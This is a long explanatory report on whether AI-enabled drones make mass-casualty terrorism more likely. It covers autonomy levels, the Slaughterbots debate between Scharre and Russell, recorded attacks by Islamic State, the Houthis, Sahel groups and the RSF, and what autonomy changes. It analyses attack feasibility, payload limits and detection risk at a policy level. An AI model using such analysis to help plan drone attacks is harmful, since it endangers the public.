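# AI-Enabled Drones and the Risk of Mass-Casualty Terrorism

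## The claim, its terms and the Slaughterbots dispute

A drone is an aircraft with no one on board. Shops sell small ones for filming and racing, and over the past decade armies and armed groups have turned the same machines into weapons. Some security analysts warn that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon take over the pilot's work, and that terrorists with modest means will then be able to kill large numbers of people from the air. Others agree that drones are dangerous but doubt both predictions. They point to small payloads, scarce skills, police work and defences, and to the guns, vehicles and bombs that terrorists already know how to use.

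The two sides often agree about what the drones can do. *Moving Targets*, a 2025 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, warns that a single terrorist could in principle send out dozens of autonomous drones at once to look for targets. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, goes further and expects that states racing to beat anti-drone defences will create a new class of weapon of mass destruction, which terrorists might then obtain. Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2022), in *Swarming Terror*, also think that attacks with many drones could cause mass casualties, but they ask why a terrorist who wanted that result would not simply build a truck bomb. The dispute is mostly about whether what is possible in principle would lead to an actual attack, and imprecise terms make it harder to settle.

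### What people mean by an "AI drone"

Writers use "AI drone" to mean at least five different arrangements. In the simplest, piloted flight, a person steers the drone all the way to its target. The "first-person view" (FPV) drones that both armies fly in Ukraine mostly work this way. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera.

In waypoint flight, an autopilot follows a route of map coordinates entered before launch, so nobody has to steer the drone. The Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range drone that Russia uses against Ukrainian cities, navigates this way by satellite and can fly more than a thousand kilometres. It needs no AI for this because it flies to a set location and does not have to recognise anything there.

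With terminal guidance, a person still picks the target, but software steers the drone for the last part of its flight. *Moving Targets* describes Ukrainian FPV drones that, once the operator locks on to an object, keep flying toward it even if the link to the operator fails.

An autonomous weapon also picks the targets. Once someone has launched it, it searches for and attacks them without further human action. The Ukrainian firm Saker makes a system that, according to the same article, can find, select and engage targets on its own.

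A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and adjust to one another. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) gives the example of a January 2017 test by the US Department of Defense in which 103 small unarmed drones made decisions collectively.

Coordination and target selection are separate, since a single autonomous weapon can select its own target and a swarm can fly to one that a person chose. A large group of drones is not necessarily a swarm. Kallenborn distinguishes swarms from "drones en masse", where people coordinate the aircraft, live or by programming them in advance, and the aircraft do not communicate with one another. Light shows are easy to misclassify. Kallenborn illustrates swarm behaviour with the thousand-drone show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but the World Economic Forum (2022) describes even larger displays as centrally controlled.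 A centrally controlled display counts as drones en masse unless the drones also respond to each other.

Journalists and analysts use the term "AI" even more loosely. War on the Rocks, an online magazine of defence commentary, credits ordinary modern drones with "fairly elementary forms of artificial intelligence". Choussat reserves the word "slaughterbot" for a small weapon that selects and hunts its own targets. "AI" can therefore describe both a camera drone that holds still in a breeze and a machine that chooses whom to kill. Ukraine's raid on Russian airbases in June 2025 shows how this misleads. Pilots flew those drones remotely, with AI targeting as a backup that in some cases finished the approach. The headline "AI drones attack airbases" would be true, but most readers would wrongly conclude that AI, rather than human pilots, carried out the raid.

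Autonomy will also arrive gradually. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, compared the process with the development of cars in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Cars gained intelligent cruise control, then lane keeping, then automatic parking. We can see how such steps lead to a self-driving car, but we can't say which step makes a car self-driving. Scharre said militaries are automating the tasks of finding and attacking targets in the same piecemeal way.

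### How many deaths, and at whose hands

No agreed death toll defines a "mass-casualty" attack. Here the term means a single attack that kills dozens of people or more. That threshold is far below what most people picture when they hear "weapon of mass destruction", but people arguing about drones conflate the two terms.

"Weapon of mass destruction" also lacks an agreed definition. Kallenborn cites a study by Seth Carus that found 20 definitions in use within the US government alone. Some list nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which excludes drones however many people they kill. Others are based on effect and are too broad, since they would include the airliners used on 11 September 2001. Kallenborn concludes that armed, fully autonomous swarms do count, because they could kill on a large scale and could not adequately tell civilians from soldiers. His conclusion does not cover drones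 that people pilot, though a few of those might kill forty people in one attack. Someone can therefore deny that terrorists will ever have drone "weapons of mass destruction" and still expect a mass-casualty drone attack next year.

The attackers differ as much as the drones do. A lone attacker has no help and is limited to equipment sold commercially. Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, finds that individuals and small cells are trying to use commercial drones more often, but that these drones can carry little, and he stresses their psychological effect. A clandestine cell can divide the work among several people, but it has to keep them all from revealing the plan. Kallenborn and colleagues think a large, well-funded organisation might train many drone pilots, but that coordinating a dozen or more would be close to impossible for a small cell.

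A group that holds territory has workshops, recruits and open ground to practise on, as Islamic State did in Iraq and Syria. A state-backed group may not need to build anything. *Rogues with Robots*, from Global ECCO, a counterterrorism education programme at the US Naval Postgraduate School, notes that many armed groups get more advanced drones from governments. It cites the drone attack of 28 January 2024 in Jordan, in which Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia that Iran supports, killed three US service members.

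Evidence about one of these attackers is a poor guide to what another could do. A Houthi strike with an Iranian-designed drone is weak evidence about what two people in a rented flat could manage, and amateurs' bungled attempts are little reason to think Hezbollah would fail.

### Four premises

The warning becomes easier to test when broken into the things that must be true for it to come true:

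1. Terrorist groups can get armed drones and use them.
2. Some of those groups would choose drones for mass killing, over the weapons they already have.
3. Autonomy removes the limits that have kept deaths from drone attacks low.
4. Defences and legal controls would not stop such attacks.

All four premises have to hold for the same group at the same time. The Houthis plainly satisfy the premise about access, but that does not support the warning about lone attackers unless lone attackers satisfy it too. A person might accept all four premises for a state-backed group but reject the first for an individual.

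The premises also affect one another. A group chooses a weapon partly on whether it expects the weapon to get through, so weak defences make drones more attractive. Good defences may push attackers back to rifles and vehicles even if they never intercept a drone. Autonomy would also make drones more attractive if it spared groups from having to find and train pilots.

Only the premise about autonomy concerns AI. Without it, the claim becomes a warning about cheap drones controlled by people, which may be serious but calls for different remedies.

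### The Slaughterbots film

These premises reached a wide public through *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute fictional film released on 12 November 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Campaigners screened it that month in Geneva, where governments were discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations. In the film, an executive presents palm-sized drones that find people by facial recognition and kill them with a small explosive charge. He boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against members of Congress and student activists. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who helped to make the film, closes it with an appeal against letting machines choose to kill humans. According to Kallenborn, the film had more than 70 million views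 by the end of 2018.

Russell argued that with ordinary weapons, the number of killings depends on how many people are willing to kill, since each rifle needs someone to aim it. Weapons that find and attack their own targets don't require more people to aim them as their number grows, so the limit becomes how many an attacker can buy and launch. Russell concluded, in a remark that Kallenborn quotes, that such weapons become weapons of mass destruction by their very nature, "because you can launch as many as you want".

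The World Economic Forum repeated the argument in 2022, but acknowledged that the computing hardware and power needed for full autonomy would then fit only on fairly large quadcopters, about half a metre across. Drones as small as those in the film would need special low-power chips that might come later.

Scharre, who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, answered the film on 22 December 2017 in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. His article, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), granted that the film worked as propaganda and called its story "very much science fiction". He did not rest this on the drones themselves. The trouble, for him, lay in what the film took for granted about everyone around them, and he found four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), a commentary by the engineer Robert Marks, reproduces:

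- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones for use as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against such drones exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons out of terrorists' hands.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre judged these to run from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". He wrote that the US government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down and capture small drones, and that chicken wire would be enough to defeat the ones in the film. The chicken wire argument is the weakest in the article, because wire can screen a window but can't be hung over every street where people walk.

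Scharre conceded that the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop", and he compared it with the cars that terrorists drive into crowds. Mind Matters took this to mean that terrorists already had slaughterbot technology, which goes well beyond what he wrote. He was distinguishing the film's scenario, in which terrorists get hold of a refined weapon that armies have built in huge numbers, from one in which amateurs make something cruder from parts on general sale. He thought governments could largely prevent the first but do very little about the second, so disproving the film's scenario would not refute the wider warning.

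His list also omits motive. It covers production, defence, leakage and ability, but not whether terrorists would want to kill this way when they have other methods.

Russell replied in the same magazine on 23 January 2018, together with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Their article, *Why You Should Fear "Slaughterbots"*, answered Scharre's objections point by point, focusing mainly on scale. They wrote that they and many other experts still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They also said the historical record contradicted his view that a treaty banning such weapons would achieve little, and they called it wishful thinking to expect more security from an unregulated arms race.

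Their arithmetic is sound, but it covers only the pilots. A group that no longer needs a hundred pilots still needs money for a hundred drones, explosives, somewhere to keep them, and members who do not talk to the police. How far those needs hold a group back depends on its organisation and on policing rather than on software.

Scharre came to much the same view of the dispute in his last article of the exchange, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, published at the start of February 2018. He thanked the four for their reply and declined to argue further. He found it interesting that people could agree on what was technically feasible and still disagree sharply about what would follow. He traced the differences to politics, sociology and "how human institutions react to technology" as much as to science and engineering. Scharre trusted governments to guard their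 arsenals and develop defences, while Russell and his co-authors trusted them to agree on a ban and keep to it, and each side doubted what the other was relying on.

Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also ran a company developing low-cost autonomous drones, took a position between the two sides. He wrote in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, that he feared the slaughterbots were coming. He wanted governments to fund defensive research immediately so that they could produce anti-drone systems quickly when the need arose.

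### What the 2018 forecasts said

Later that February, 26 researchers, including Scharre, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a broader survey of how people might misuse AI. It covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. On drones, it argued that software can do a task more cheaply than a person and can be copied, so a program that flies one drone can fly a hundred. More people could therefore carry out a given attack, and each of them could do more damage. It added that an attacker who doesn't have to be present or look at the victim may be more willing to kill.

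They sketched several possibilities for physical attacks. Terrorists might turn commercial systems into weapons, and automation might give unskilled people abilities that used to take training. One person might launch many armed autonomous drones, swarms might carry out rapid coordinated attacks, and attackers might be far from the attack in both distance and time. They did not offer these as firm predictions, and warned that some might prove technically impossible within the five years.

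Brundage and colleagues blamed AI for only part of this. Cheap drones had already given small groups a kind of precise long-range attack that once required cruise missiles, and they wrote that this danger "exists independently of AI", though autonomy would magnify it. They expected attackers to gain on defenders in the near term, because the means of attack were spreading while defences were expensive and would mostly protect places such as airports and military bases. But they also listed obstacles. An attacker needs a payload as well as a drone, and developed countries have long restricted explosive materials with reasonable success. Police and intelligence services also uncover many plots before they are carried out.

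The five-year period ended in February 2023, and Scharre's last article also contained forecasts, so some of this can now be checked. Scharre had just seen reports of 13 home-made drones attacking a Russian airbase in Syria. He predicted that non-state groups would carry out more attacks of that kind, at larger scales and with more autonomy, and would eventually use swarms. He thought it unlikely that their attacks would be large enough to count as mass destruction.

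The researcher Håvard Haugstvedt counted 1,107 drone attacks by violent non-state groups between 2017 and 2023, according to International Policy Digest. This total does not show whether attacks became more frequent over the period.

Autonomy has come more slowly. In January 2026, Bateman and Feldstein were still asking in *Every War Is Now a Drone War* why full autonomy had not appeared, although states and armed groups were hurrying to mass-produce drones. Choussat, who is as worried as anyone, acknowledged in July 2026 that people still piloted most small drones in Ukraine and that AI handled only the end of the flight. He names no terrorist group that has used a swarm. Brundage and colleagues thought a lone attacker with a fleet of autonomous drones was plausible by 2023, but in 2025 *Moving Targets* still described this as possible "in principle".

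The prediction about unskilled attackers has proved more accurate, though largely for reasons other than AI. Dass attributes the lower barriers to easily bought drones, 3D printers, and instruction manuals that terrorist groups distribute online.

Scharre's doubt about mass destruction has been correct so far. He set no end date, however, so no period without mass destruction can confirm it. Only an attack on that scale would refute it, and one that killed fifty people would be too small.

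## What armed groups have done with drones, and why most attackers choose other weapons

Officials or rescue workers have blamed non-state groups for at least three drone attacks that each killed more than fifty people, one in Syria in 2023 and two in Sudan in 2025. All three happened during civil wars, and there is no sign that AI was used in any of them. Most of the other attacks on record killed a handful of people or nobody. Many groups can clearly get and use armed drones, which is consistent with the premise about access. But the groups that used them on a significant scale had territory, money or a friendly government, and a small cell usually has none of these.

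### Islamic State and the groups that Iran supplies

Islamic State was the first group to arm shop-bought drones in large numbers without a government's help. It first used them to film and scout in Iraq and Syria. In October 2016 a booby-trapped drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and at its peak the group was making 60 to 100 bombing runs a month. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US special operations, recalled 70 of its drones flying over the battle for Mosul within 24 hours in early 2017. The drones were piloted by people and dropped small munitions. They badly disrupted the Iraqi advance, but no single drone attack by the group is recorded as having killed dozens of people.

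Islamic State's drone programme needed substantial resources. The group held Mosul, with its factories and university, and recruited engineers from abroad. One branch of its supply network bought equipment from at least 16 companies in seven countries, and one front company handled more than $500,000 of drone-related purchases in the first half of 2016.

Iran supplied Hezbollah and the Houthis with drones, parts and training. Hezbollah flew a drone over northern Israel in 2004 and launched at least three more in the 2006 war, all of which Israel shot down. Its deadliest drone strike on Israel killed four soldiers at a training base near Binyamina in October 2024. In January 2019, a Houthi drone attack on a military parade at Yemen's al-Anad airbase killed six people, including the head of military intelligence. In July 2024, a Houthi drone flew from Yemen to Tel Aviv and killed one person.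 The long-range models follow preset waypoints rather than relying on AI.

Other governments have helped armed groups too. Ukraine reportedly gave about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's government in December 2024. The group also had its own workshops.

### The Sahel

Armed groups in the Sahel, the dry belt of Africa south of the Sahara, are a better test of what a group can do without a sponsor. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) covers 245 drone incidents in seven countries between September 2023 and July 2026. The AI in the title refers to the paper's simulation of attack and defence, not to the drones. The most active group is JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, which made the first recorded strike. The most skilled is the Azawad Liberation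 Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali. Two branches of Islamic State also fly armed drones.

Armed groups don't publish their training records, so Lyammouri and Milnes used figures from Ukrainian drone schools, adjusted for local conditions such as heat, dust and the supply of recruits, to estimate how long each new kind of attack took to prepare. They estimate that JNIM's first strike took about three months, and that a cross-border attack combining drones and ground troops in June 2025 took about fourteen. These are model estimates, and the real figures could differ a good deal.

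Lyammouri and Milnes's most striking case is the FLA's attack on an army camp at Gao airport, in Mali, on 11 March 2026. Eighteen pilots flew about 25 drones in two waves. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12, and satellite images taken the next day showed no major damage. Lyammouri and Milnes call this a swarm but acknowledge that it fails the stricter definitions. It was a multi-drone attack, with nearly one pilot per drone. They estimate that the attack took 8,600 hours of training, about 180 practice drones and a support team of about 54 people, and that preparation may have begun as early as July 2024.

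Those numbers show how much training autonomy might save. But Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of drones, rather than of ability, is probably holding these groups back. The groups have tried every advanced tactic at least once but used none of them in volume. Ukraine made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, and matching even a small part of that would take an industry or a state sponsor. Better software would not provide either, although a group that lost fewer drones in training would have more left to use.

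There is little evidence of AI in the drones themselves. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a 2026 paper by Broekaert and Clarke on Islamic State's use of AI, notes an earlier suggestion by Milnes and Lyammouri that JNIM might be using open-source AI models to help modify its drones. The paper says more evidence is needed to settle the point.

### Attacks that killed dozens

On 5 October 2023 at least two explosions hit a graduation ceremony at the military academy in Homs, Syria, where cadets had gathered with their families. PBS's *Syrian official says 80 dead, 240 wounded in drone strike* (2023) reported the health minister's first count. His ministry later raised the death toll to 89, and a Syrian monitoring group put it above 120. United Nations investigators verified 63 deaths, 37 of them civilians, and reported that most accounts pointed to armed drones.

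No group claimed the attack. Al Majalla's *Culpability over Homs drone attack shrouded in mystery* reports that the army first blamed "terrorist organisations" without naming one. Officials later accused a jihadist group based in Idlib, in the rebel-held north-west. Who supplied the drones and how they flew remain unknown. Even on the lowest count, the attack passed the threshold for mass casualties, and no one has offered evidence that it required a swarm or an autonomous weapon.

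Drones have killed far more people in Sudan. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that once served the state, have fought Sudan's army since April 2023. On 19 September 2025 a drone hit a mosque in El Fasher during dawn prayers and killed about 70 people. Local rescue workers blamed the RSF, which was besieging the city. On 4 December 2025 a drone attack on a kindergarten and a hospital in Kalogi, in South Kordofan, killed more than 100 people, according to the World Health Organization. Sudanese officials blamed the RSF. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reported that a single strike in October 2026 killed at least 31 civilians near a site for displaced people in Blue Nile State. The army controlled that area, but that alone does not establish who launched the drone.

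The UN human rights office counted at least 306 people killed by drone strikes in the first three weeks of that month, according to allAfrica, and said drones had caused most of the year's civilian deaths in the war. It attributed the strikes to both the army and the RSF, so not all of these deaths were caused by a non-state group. The average strike kills far fewer people than the worst ones. Amnesty International investigated nine RSF strikes in and around El Obeid between June and August 2026, and allAfrica gives the toll as 37 civilians, or about four per strike.

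The RSF is a poor model for a terrorist cell because it has tens of thousands of fighters and governs large areas. In 2025 Amnesty traced Chinese-made guided bombs, of a type that large military drones carry, to the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming the RSF. The RSF's attacks in Sudan therefore show that a non-state force with a wealthy backer can kill dozens of people with one drone, but we can infer little from them about what anyone could do with a drone from a shop.

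### Cartels, assassins and lone plotters

Criminal groups use drones mostly against rivals and the security forces. Mexican cartels have dropped explosives from commercial drones since about 2020, and in August 2024 Mexico's army acknowledged that such attacks had killed some of its soldiers. In Colombia, a guerrilla faction killed a ten-year-old boy in July 2024 when it dropped a grenade from a drone. In August 2025 the authorities said a drone had brought down a police helicopter in Antioquia, an attack that killed 13 officers. These drones also had human pilots. The groups had cash, rural territory and stocks of explosives. They were mostly fighting over land and smuggling routes, and a mass killing of civilians would be of little use for that.

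Drone assassination attempts have had mixed results. In August 2018 two drones exploded near President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela as he addressed a parade in Caracas, wounding several soldiers but not Maduro. Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, survived a drone attack on his home in November 2021. But the al-Anad strike killed its apparent target, and in 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's drone unit killed a Syrian military security chief in Hama.

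Lone plotters in Western countries have achieved the least. In 2011 Rezwan Ferdaus, a physics graduate from Massachusetts, planned to fly model aircraft filled with explosives into the Pentagon and the US Capitol. He wanted them to steer by satellite navigation, so they would not have needed a pilot. But he had no explosives, and he tried to get them from undercover FBI agents he believed were al-Qaeda members. A court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. A Tennessee man also confided in undercover agents before the FBI arrested him in November 2024 on a charge of planning to fly a bomb into an electricity substation.

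Both men got far enough to alarm the police, and their search for help and explosives exposed them. Autonomy would not have changed either outcome. This record omits plots that went undetected or that the police never made public, but a successful attack would have been hard to hide.

### Bursts and plateaus

The terrorism researchers Don Rassler and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argued in March 2025 that armed groups' use of drones has changed in short bursts between long periods of little change, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium, after the idea in evolutionary biology. In their account, armed groups experimented with drones from the 1990s to 2014 with little success. Islamic State then expanded what such groups could do with drones within about three years. From 2018 to 2024, most groups copied or refined its methods, and only the Houthis, with Iranian help, moved well beyond them.

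Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage expect the war in Ukraine to cause the next jump in armed groups' use of drones. Anyone watching the war has been able to learn how to use cheap drones in larger numbers, at higher speeds and over longer distances, while commercial models keep getting cheaper and easier to fly. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage think first-person-view (FPV) drones will spread to many more groups within a few years.

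They think a group without territory, secure supplies or state help would struggle to keep up a large drone campaign, and would be more likely to save its drones for a single attack or a short series. They regard arming the drone as the main hurdle for an individual attacker, and the point at which investigators have a good chance of catching that person. They expect people to keep controlling the drones in the near term, with true swarms coming later.

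Yearly attack counts fit Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage's thesis of a plateau only loosely. Håvard Haugstvedt counted 252 drone attacks by non-state groups in 2017, 35 in 2018 and 265 in 2023. However, Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage were describing methods and capability more than the number of attacks.

Events in the Sahel since their article match part of the forecast. The FLA took up FPV drones in 2025 and improved quickly, and Lyammouri and Milnes found that the delay before one group copies another has shrunk to as little as two months. But JNIM has shown no new capability in over a year. It has gone back to dropping bombs from reusable drones, which suits a group that is short of them. Although methods are spreading quickly, the larger death tolls have come from Sudan, where the drones are not hobby models.

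### Why attackers keep to guns, vehicles and bombs

The record so far mostly concerns what armed groups can do, not whether they would choose drones for mass killing. On that question, the most developed argument for concern comes from Audrey Kurth Cronin, a historian of terrorism. In *Power to the People* (2020), she argues that violent groups gain most from open technologies, which anyone can buy and adapt. Her historical examples include dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. As Broekaert and Clarke summarise her theory, such groups tend to adopt tools that are cheap, easy to find and use, portable, simple to hide and on general sale. Adoption is also more likely if the tool is one of several new technologies that strengthen one another.

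Commercial drones fit that description well, but autonomous weapons do not yet, because most are not for sale and a home-made one takes skill to build and test. By Cronin's criteria, terrorists should adopt piloted drones first, and autonomous ones when they become available ready-made or as easy-to-use software. Rifles and rented trucks also meet these criteria, so the theory explains why a group might add drones to its arsenal but does much less to explain why it would give up its other weapons for them.

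Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian make the opposing case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They argue that most terrorist groups are conservative because failure does them so much harm. A bomb that does not explode wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and testing a new weapon gives the police more chances to notice. Guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. That figure counts attacks rather than deaths, and a bomb carried by a drone would still count as a bomb, so it shows that groups favor guns and explosives more than it shows that they reject drones.

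In 2008, long before cheap quadcopters existed, Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, reached a similar view. They compared drones and cruise missiles with other ways of carrying out the same attacks and judged both a niche threat, since attackers could usually get the result they wanted by simpler means. Drones have since become far cheaper and easier to fly, so the conclusion needs fresh support, but comparing a drone with the attacker's next best option is still the right method. A later RAND study judged only about 5 percent of the commercial drones on the market in 2020 suitable for one-way explosive attacks, a share that has probably grown.

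Attackers also stay with familiar weapons because they already have the practical knowledge to make and use them. Broekaert and Clarke draw on Jackson's distinction between what a manual can teach and what people learn only by doing. Islamic State's car bombs became less effective late in the battle for Mosul, mainly because so many of the engineers who made them had died. Software might preserve some piloting skill after a pilot dies, but it would not preserve the skill of making bombs.

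The deaths from well-known attacks make the comparison concrete.

| Attack | Means | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, November 2015 | Guns and suicide bombs, a team of attackers | 130 |
| Nice, July 2016 | Truck, one attacker | 86 |
| Christchurch, March 2019 | Guns, one attacker | 51 |
| Homs, October 2023 | Drones, attacker unknown | 63 verified, 89 by official count |
| New Orleans, January 2025 | Truck, one attacker | 14 |
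| El Fasher mosque, September 2025 | Drone, blamed on the RSF | About 70 |
| Kalogi, December 2025 | Drones, blamed on the RSF | More than 100 |

The worst drone attacks have killed at least as many people as the worst attacks by a lone driver or gunman, but the attackers had far more behind them. The RSF had an army, a war and supplies from abroad, while the man who killed 86 people in Nice had a truck. The table shows extreme cases, and most attacks with guns or vehicles kill few people or none. Even so, a lone attacker who wants to kill dozens has several precedents, none of which has so far involved a drone.

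Attackers can also use new technology without changing weapons. The New Orleans driver scouted the street with smart glasses, as Broekaert and Clarke describe, before killing people with a truck. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to attack Israeli observation posts on the Gaza border, but gunmen did most of the killing that followed. A tally of deaths by weapon doesn't show how such technology contributed. Drones may raise death tolls more by helping gunmen than by replacing them.

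Some attackers might prefer drones anyway. Those unwilling to die can operate one from a distance and perhaps escape. Broekaert and Clarke point out that FPV drones also produce dramatic footage, and Islamic State first used drones for propaganda. Neither motive requires dozens of deaths. Among people who want to kill as many as possible, Byman and Subrahmanian worry most about cults and nihilists, who have no supporters to lose. Few of them have the organisation that a large drone attack has so far required, though Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that pursued biological weapons, had scientists and engineers among its members.

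### Whether the restraint will last

Terrorists' preference for proven weapons protects the public from drone attacks only while drones remain unproven. Once a new method has worked, the same caution can lead others to copy it quickly, as happened with vehicle attacks. Jihadist propagandists had urged followers to drive into crowds for years before the Nice attack, with little response. Within about a year of Nice, attackers had done so in Berlin, London and Barcelona.

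Experts have misjudged terrorists' use of drones before. Broekaert and Clarke quote the analyst Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits that he and many colleagues dismissed early worries about drones. They had pictured terrorists trying to copy large American military aircraft, but Islamic State bought small drones instead. A forecast that terrorists will never manage a Ukrainian-style AI drone could fail in the same way if something much cruder is good enough.

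Broekaert and Clarke see no clear evidence that Islamic State has carried out AI-enabled attacks or adopted fully autonomous drones. Its supporters have discussed asking chatbots for drone software, but the two researchers found no working results. They expect some branches to adapt open-source navigation tools for commercial drones, though they say terrorists may still find simple piloted drones more efficient. They consider a sudden attack with dozens or hundreds of semi-autonomous drones unlikely but foreseeable.

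The Homs attack is the obvious candidate for imitation. It happened more than three years ago, but neither they nor Byman and Subrahmanian, writing in 2026, cite an imitation by terrorists outside a war zone. One reason may be that nobody claimed the attack. Anyone could understand the methods used in Nice and Christchurch from the news, but the public still does not know who attacked Homs, which drones they used or how long they had prepared.

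## What autonomy adds to a cheap piloted drone

An attack with piloted drones faces five limits: the pilot needs skill, the radio link can fail, every drone needs its own pilot, the police may catch the pilot, and a small drone carries little. Autonomy does almost nothing about payload. It eases the other four limits to different degrees, but simpler techniques already ease some of them.

### The limits one at a time

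Autonomy most clearly reduces the skill a pilot needs. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers, reports that soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. The attack on Gao airport in Mali, by contrast, took an estimated 8,600 hours of training. But the Ukrainian soldiers receive drones that an industry has built, tested and repaired for them. A group that had to make its own would need fewer pilots but more engineers, who may be harder to find. The reduction in training also matters mostly for FPV drones, since an ordinary camera drone already steadies itself and takes little practice to fly.

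AI is only one of three ways to fly a drone without a radio link. A drone following preset waypoints needs no link if the target stays where it is. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, and both armies in Ukraine fly such drones because radio jamming does not affect them. The cable leaves a person in full control, but each drone still needs a pilot. Autonomy adds the ability to follow a moving target when the drone has no working link of any kind.

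Autonomy could matter most by reducing the number of pilots needed per drone, and Stuart Russell's argument about scale depends on that reduction. Waypoint flight already lets a few people launch many drones at fixed places, as Russia does with its Shaheds. Terminal guidance reduces the number of pilots much less than people tend to assume, because someone still has to pick a target for each drone. To attack many moving targets, one person would need drones that pick their own targets. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" said that one operator could control several strikes at once with such drones.

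A remote pilot is already some distance from the attack, and someone using waypoint flight does not have to watch it. Autonomy would also let an attacker strike moving targets without watching, but it would not stop police from catching a plotter during preparations, as the FBI caught Rezwan Ferdaus.

Software cannot make a drone carry a heavier payload, and it may reduce what the drone can carry. Developers told Euromaidan Press that more computing adds weight and draws power, which leaves less for everything else. Better guidance does waste fewer payloads, which would help a group that is short of them, but the group still has to obtain each one it uses.

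### An invented example

As a hypothetical example of how these effects combine, suppose an operator with one piloted drone has a 1-in-4 chance of getting it to the target. Suppose also that the same operator could launch ten autonomous drones, each with a 1-in-2 chance.

| | One piloted drone | Ten autonomous drones |
|---|---|---|
| Expected arrivals per operator | 0.25 | 5 |
| Payloads needed | 1 | 10 |
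| Expected arrivals per payload | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Harm from each arrival | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Autonomy increases the number of drones that arrive per operator twentyfold. A factor of ten comes from launching more drones and a factor of two from better guidance. A group with plenty of payloads and a single pilot would therefore gain the full twentyfold, while a group with plenty of pilots and few payloads would gain only the doubling.

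Acquiring more payloads also raises the risk of discovery. If, for example, each one brings a 1-in-10 chance that the police discover the plot, a group has a 90 percent chance of staying hidden with one payload and about a 35 percent chance with ten. Accounting for the plots that fail before launch reduces the twentyfold gain to about eightfold, which is still a large increase. A group that could buy all ten at once, or get them from a government, would avoid most of the added risk.

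Five is also only an average. The ten drones run copies of the same program instead of having separate pilots who make different mistakes, so if the software misreads the scene, most of them will probably fail together.

### Ukraine in late 2026

Drones now do most of the killing in Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's former defence minister, put their share of battlefield strikes above 95 percent (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure measures how much the armies rely on drones of any kind, whether autonomous or flown by a person all the way to the target.

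Terminal guidance spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that large-scale use of terminal guidance began on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range drones in 2026. That spring, the longer-range drones began hitting Russian supply convoys far behind the front.

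CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so a target that used to take eight or nine drones may now take one or two. This lowers the cost per target, even though each drone costs more. The Fourth Law, a manufacturer, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20 to 80 percent in preliminary results.

These numbers agree with each other, but they come from interviews and from a company that sells drones, and neither source describes a controlled trial. They also come from a front line with heavy jamming, where much of the improvement comes from drones no longer crashing when the signal drops. Without jamming, a piloted drone would fail less often, so the same software would improve its chances by less. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the fourfold gain from the Donbas to a terrorist attack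 elsewhere.

The software is much worse at picking targets. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported in June 2025 that drones with machine vision still relied on people to tell one target from another. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed things that human pilots could see, including Russian tanks. Merlin Hipp, a German developer, was more optimistic, saying that his company's model identified Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty and that the next version would match the best pilots. But a certainty score is the program's own estimate and doesn't measure how often it is right.

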